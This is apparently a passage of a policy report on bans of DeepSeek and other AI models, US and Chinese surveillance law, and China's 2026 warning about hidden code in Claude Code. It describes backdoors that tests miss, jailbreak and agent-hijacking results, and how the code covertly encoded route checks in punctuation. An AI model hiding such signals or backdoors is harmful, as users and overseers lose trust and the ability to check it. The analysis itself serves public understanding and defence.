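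Congress wrote a ban into law that December. Kaspersky sued, arguing in part that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2018, accepting that the ban was meant to protect government networks rather than to punish Kaspersky. DeepSeek would probably have similar difficulty challenging an order that concerns only what agencies buy and run.

Kaspersky's antivirus software is a good comparison for DeepSeek's app. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, receives constant updates from its maker and may send suspicious files back for analysis. In October 2017, the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping them, but its software had the access and live connection needed for such an operation, whether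 or not the company knew about it.

A downloaded model has no such connection to DeepSeek. DeepSeek can't update the copy in Virginia or retrieve files through it, so the company would have had to plant any harmful behaviour before release.

The DHS order also covers other companies' products that incorporate or derive from DeepSeek's technology. The department's 2017 Kaspersky directive did not address Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, though Congress soon extended the ban to anything the company had developed "in whole or in part". DHS included such products in the DeepSeek order from the start, even though DeepSeek's influence on later products is harder to define. An inspector can find antivirus code in a program but cannot attribute any particular section of a distilled model's weights to DeepSeek.

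### Other bans on DeepSeek

Most earlier restrictions covered devices and networks. Texas, New York and Virginia imposed theirs in early 2025. Virginia's order bars state employees from using DeepSeek on government devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and anyone from using it over the state's wifi (Inside Global Tech, 2025). It does not stop visitors to state offices from using the app over mobile data. According to Digital Policy Alert, the governor cited the app's unencrypted traffic, its weakness against jailbreaks and possible access by Beijing.

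Foreign governments took similar steps. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, separately from the privacy regulator's case. Australia banned it from federal government devices that month, Taiwan told government agencies not to use it, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July. These measures mainly address the risk with the best evidence, which is that employees will type official information into a Chinese service.

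The defence authorization act for 2026, passed in December 2025, banned DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The DHS order extended the restrictions to ordinary civilian systems. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 765, would also have removed DeepSeek from executive agencies. But Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application and services from its owner, the hedge fund High Flyer, so a start-up's distilled model would probably have fallen outside it.

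Other proposals go beyond DeepSeek. In 2025, legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices. That June, members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have the same federal council list AI from adversary countries and would bar agencies from using it, except for purposes such as research and testing. The House committees that investigated Airbnb and Cursor made a similar recommendation.

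### Origin or security standards

A ban on one company is hard to defend as a complete policy. Concerns about Chinese law apply equally to Alibaba and Moonshot, and the way DeepSeek's app handles data has little bearing on a model running in Virginia. The 2018 act may partly explain why the order covers only DeepSeek, since it is designed for judging particular suppliers and products, and DeepSeek may be the first Chinese AI developer the council got to.

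One alternative is to exclude every model from an adversary country, which avoids relying on tests that a developer can prepare for. Evaluations can't show what Chinese security officials will demand of a developer next year, and existing scanners can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor. Federal agencies would lose fairly little because they can buy the leading American models, which are better, though a start-up that needs to download and modify a model would lose more.

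The other alternative is to set security standards for every model, whoever made it. The government's FedRAMP programme already does something similar for cloud services by checking suppliers against a common list of controls. For AI, the government could require that only approved staff can reach the data, that agents resist hijacking in independent tests, and that suppliers disclose the base model. It could impose such rules through contract terms. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued an AI policy in October that agencies can use before formal rulemaking.

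Standards would catch problems that a ban based on country of origin misses. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted every published hijacking attack that CAISI tried. An agency that considered only nationality would miss both results. A rule limiting who can access the data would also exclude DeepSeek's app without naming DeepSeek or China.

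The case for standards is weakest on backdoors, which tests can easily miss. It therefore makes sense to apply standards everywhere and also ban models by origin where a hidden failure would be disastrous, such as in systems that control power stations. Summarizing grants doesn't require the ban. The drawback is that an agency may misjudge which systems are sensitive enough to need it.

Beijing objects to the order as discriminatory. In Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". The commerce ministry went further, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), calling the ban a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies and promising "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms China's interests.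 The complaint has some merit where the order covers products hosted in America, but it does not address the concern about official prompts stored in China, and governments commonly refuse to entrust their own data to a rival's companies.

### Free-speech limits on a wider ban

The government has much more freedom to restrict software on its own devices than to ban it for the public, as two federal court rulings on TikTok in late 2023 illustrate. One judge upheld Texas's ban on the app on state devices, even for professors at public universities. Another blocked Montana from banning it statewide, finding that the ban probably violated the First Amendment.

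In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and they relied on the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million American users from China. Congress could make much the same argument for a national ban on DeepSeek's app, though it has far fewer American users.

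That argument wouldn't support a ban on downloading DeepSeek's weights, since a self-hosted copy sends no data to China. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a similar ban in January 2025, in a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Appeals courts have treated computer source code as speech, but whether model weights qualify is much less settled. The government could cite the risk of backdoors, but it would then need to explain why a total ban was necessary when users could isolate the model.

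A ban aimed at party-line answers would be even harder to defend. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. Americans may read the Chinese government's account of Tibet, and a court might well decide that they may also download a model that repeats it.

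## China's warning about Claude Code

In July 2026, a Chinese government platform accused the American developer Anthropic of hiding a "security backdoor" in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had already admitted that the hidden code existed. But the code revealed much less about users than the warning implied, and it gave nobody control of their computers.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which China's industry ministry runs, issued the warning on 8 July. Asokan (2026), in *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*, gives its formal name as the Network Security Threat and Vulnerability Information Sharing Platform. Chinese companies must report software flaws to this same platform. According to Reuters, the NVDB said Claude Code could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent. The warning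 covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which Anthropic released between April and late June. The NVDB told users to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the code that could do this.

### Three answers in a line of punctuation

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 first exposed the code, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Two developers then published analyses. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) examines version 2.1.196. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026) compares several versions and finds that the behaviour began in 2.1.91.

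Claude Code normally sends prompts straight to Anthropic, but users can give it a different address, such as that of a company's internal gateway or a reseller. The hidden code acted only if a user had done this. It checked the address against a disguised list of 147 domains, including those of Baidu, Alibaba and resellers of Claude, and against 11 keywords such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". It also checked whether the computer's clock was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi.

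The program recorded the results in the sentence that gives the model today's date. It used one of four nearly identical apostrophes to show whether the address matched the domain list, the keywords, both or neither. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. A person reading the sentence would probably have noticed nothing.

The "location" in the NVDB's warning was thus only a time zone. Schmalbach found no attempt to look up the user's internet address or detect a VPN. The "identity-related identifiers" may have referred to the suspected link to a Chinese lab or to the user's email address. The program adds the email address, when it has one, to the same part of the prompt, but in plain text.

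Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, and he pointed out that the marker would reach Anthropic only if the intermediary forwarded the full prompt. Someone who used Claude Code with DeepSeek's model would have sent the marker to DeepSeek instead.

The NVDB was right that Anthropic had hidden the check from users, but it exaggerated in calling the code a "backdoor", since the code didn't give anyone access to users' machines. Thereallo called it "not a malicious feature", and Schmalbach preferred "covert route fingerprinting" to "proven spyware". Both still thought Anthropic should have disclosed it, because developers let Claude Code read their files and run commands. Anthropic already receives users' prompts, which often include source code, so the marker added little to what the company could learn about their work.

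### Anthropic's reply

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said the marker was an experiment launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation. The team had since built stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while", he said. Anthropic then removed the marker. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of what happened.

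Anthropic had reason to look for such traffic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba did not comment. Thereallo, however, thought a serious adversary could easily evade the check, for example by changing the time zone or the address, and that it was more likely to flag ordinary developers with unusual setups.

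After the NVDB's warning, Anthropic said it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*). This reply does not address the complaint about secrecy. The check also ran on computers outside China if their owners had set a custom address.

### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba acted before the government did. On 3 July, an employee confirmed that the company would bar staff from using Anthropic's tools starting on 10 July, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026). Alibaba told staff to switch to Qoder, its own coding assistant.

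Security was probably not Alibaba's only motive. Anthropic had accused it of distillation a few weeks earlier, and Alibaba's Qoder competes with Claude Code. An anonymous source also told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal trouble if its staff broke Anthropic's terms, according to Belanger (2026) in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*.

Cai Peng, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, predicted that more Chinese companies would abandon foreign AI tools (Chang, 2026, *Beyond Claude Code*). Zhong Lun wrote Huawei's opinion on the Intelligence Law. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) names ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode among the likely beneficiaries. Both predictions were made without counts of developers who had switched.

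### Code that people can read

The accusation against Claude Code was much easier to check than one about a model, because the marker was part of an ordinary program, while a trained backdoor consists of weights that nobody can read line by line. Thereallo found the function and worked out what activated it. Schmalbach ran a copy with different addresses and time zones and got the predicted apostrophes. Anyone could repeat this test, and Anthropic could remove the function without retraining Claude. Malwarebytes advised developers to capture the program's requests in a test environment and look for odd characters.

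People still took about three months to find it, even though Claude Code is widely used and the disguise was weak. A company gains little from being able to inspect its software if it never does so.

None of this work tested Claude's weights, which Anthropic does not release. Chinese researchers therefore cannot scan Claude for a hidden trigger, while American researchers can scan Qwen because its weights are public. This leaves Chinese buyers of closed American models less able to check for backdoors than American buyers of open-weight Chinese models.

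### Relay services and the minister's article

On 8 June, China's Ministry of State Security had warned developers about "relay services", which resell access to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports the ministry's concern that some operators stored users' data without adequate encryption and might leak or sell it. The advice is sensible, but it mainly concerns the resellers rather than the American models. Anthropic's hidden code checked for some of the same resellers.

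The minister, Chen Yixin, went further in an article of 13 September. He called Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure because they help people find vulnerabilities and write malware. He gave no example of an attack, as Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. The concern is reasonable, given what AI agents using mostly Chinese models did to South Korea's banks. But the danger he describes comes from attackers using a model against China, so Chinese companies could not avoid it by refusing to use American models.

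### What American law can compel

To see whether the argument for avoiding Chinese developers' services also applies to American ones, suppose the journalist in Lisbon switches from her Hangzhou chatbot to one from San Francisco.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Those companies probably include chatbot developers. An analyst at the National Security Agency could select the journalist's account if the agency expected it to yield foreign intelligence, which the act defines broadly enough to include information about foreign affairs. A secret court approves the general rules for choosing targets each year, but no judge would review the decision to target her. The company would have to keep the demand secret.

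The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control for criminal investigations, even if they store it abroad, so moving her chats to Frankfurt would not put them out of investigators' reach. To read them, investigators would generally need a warrant from a judge who found probable cause that the chats contained evidence of a crime.

| | Section 702 | CLOUD Act | Chinese laws |
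|---|---|---|---|
| Court involvement | A secret court approves the rules, not each target | A judge issues a warrant for the content of chats | The data-access provisions mention no court |
| Right to contest | The company can challenge a demand in the secret court | The company can challenge the warrant in court | The company can complain to the authorities |
| Public reporting | The government publishes yearly totals, and companies publish ranges | Many companies publish counts of demands | Neither the state nor the companies routinely publish counts |
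| Protection of foreigners | Weak, because the law exists to target them | Much the same warrant requirement as for Americans | No independent remedy |

US companies have used their right to contest government demands for data, though not always successfully. In 2007, Yahoo refused a demand under the short-lived law that preceded Section 702. It lost in the secret courts in 2008, after the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo's Chinese business had handed over Shi Tao's account details in 2004. No Chinese company is publicly known to have fought a similar demand from state security in court.

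The secret court is a real but limited check. In 2011, it ruled that part of the NSA's collection under Section 702 was unconstitutional, mainly because the agency also collected Americans' messages. Foreigners abroad generally do not have the same constitutional protection. American agencies also collect data overseas under a presidential order, without court approval.

As a resident of the European Union, the journalist could complain to an American review body through Portugal's data-protection authority. The body would not tell her whether anyone had read her chats. A 2022 executive order created the body, so a president could abolish it. Someone in Shanghai cannot use it because the United States has not extended the scheme to China.

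American officials can also pressure a company without using these laws. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes how Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Belanger reports that Anthropic sued. The company also criticised the decision publicly. Doing the same would be very risky for a Chinese developer. But one of the limits concerned mass surveillance of Americans, so it would not protect the journalist or anyone in China.

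### Whether the argument runs both ways

The argument about data exposure applies to American models as well as Chinese ones. A Chinese ministry has good reason to keep its documents out of Claude, as an American department does to keep its own out of DeepSeek's app. Each government can secretly obtain foreigners' data from companies under its jurisdiction, and neither promises to exempt the other's officials.

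The public evidence of such collection is stronger for the United States than for China. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that the NSA was obtaining foreigners' data from Google, Microsoft and other companies, and the US government reported about 290,000 foreign targets under Section 702 for 2024. No comparable documents about Chinese AI companies are public. The difference is partly because American law requires some disclosure and journalists could publish the leaks, so it is poor evidence that China collects less.

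American agencies have also rigged products. In 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 countries. Foreign governments therefore have some reason to worry about backdoors in American AI, although nobody has publicly shown that an American model contains one.

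The Claude Code marker is weak support for that worry because no public evidence suggests that an American agency requested the marker or received its results. The House Select Committee's claim about DeepSeek and China Mobile also lacked public evidence that a government had requested or received the data, though Anthropic at least confirmed what its code did.

The two countries differ most in what a company can do after receiving a government demand. An American developer can go to court, sometimes win and often publish something about the demand later. These checks protect Americans best, Europeans somewhat and Chinese users hardly at all. The argument also does not apply to party-line answers, because American law, unlike Chinese law, does not require public chatbots to uphold the ruling party's values.

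### Countries that depend on both

Third countries have to worry about losing access as well as being spied on. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected users. Bork quotes former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country relying on foreign technology could "have the plug pulled overnight".

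Companies can also lose access to AI models without a new government order. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase stopped their bankers in Hong Kong from using Anthropic's models because the banks interpreted the company's regional terms strictly.

A bank in Brazil that sends customer records to a Chinese or American chatbot gives a foreign government a way to obtain them. If the bank hosts Qwen or an American open-weight model itself, it avoids this risk, and the developer cannot switch the model off. But the other risks remain, and the best closed models are more capable. The bank may choose on price anyway, since DeepSeek V4 Pro costs nearly one sixtieth as much as Fable 5 per output token, according to Bork.
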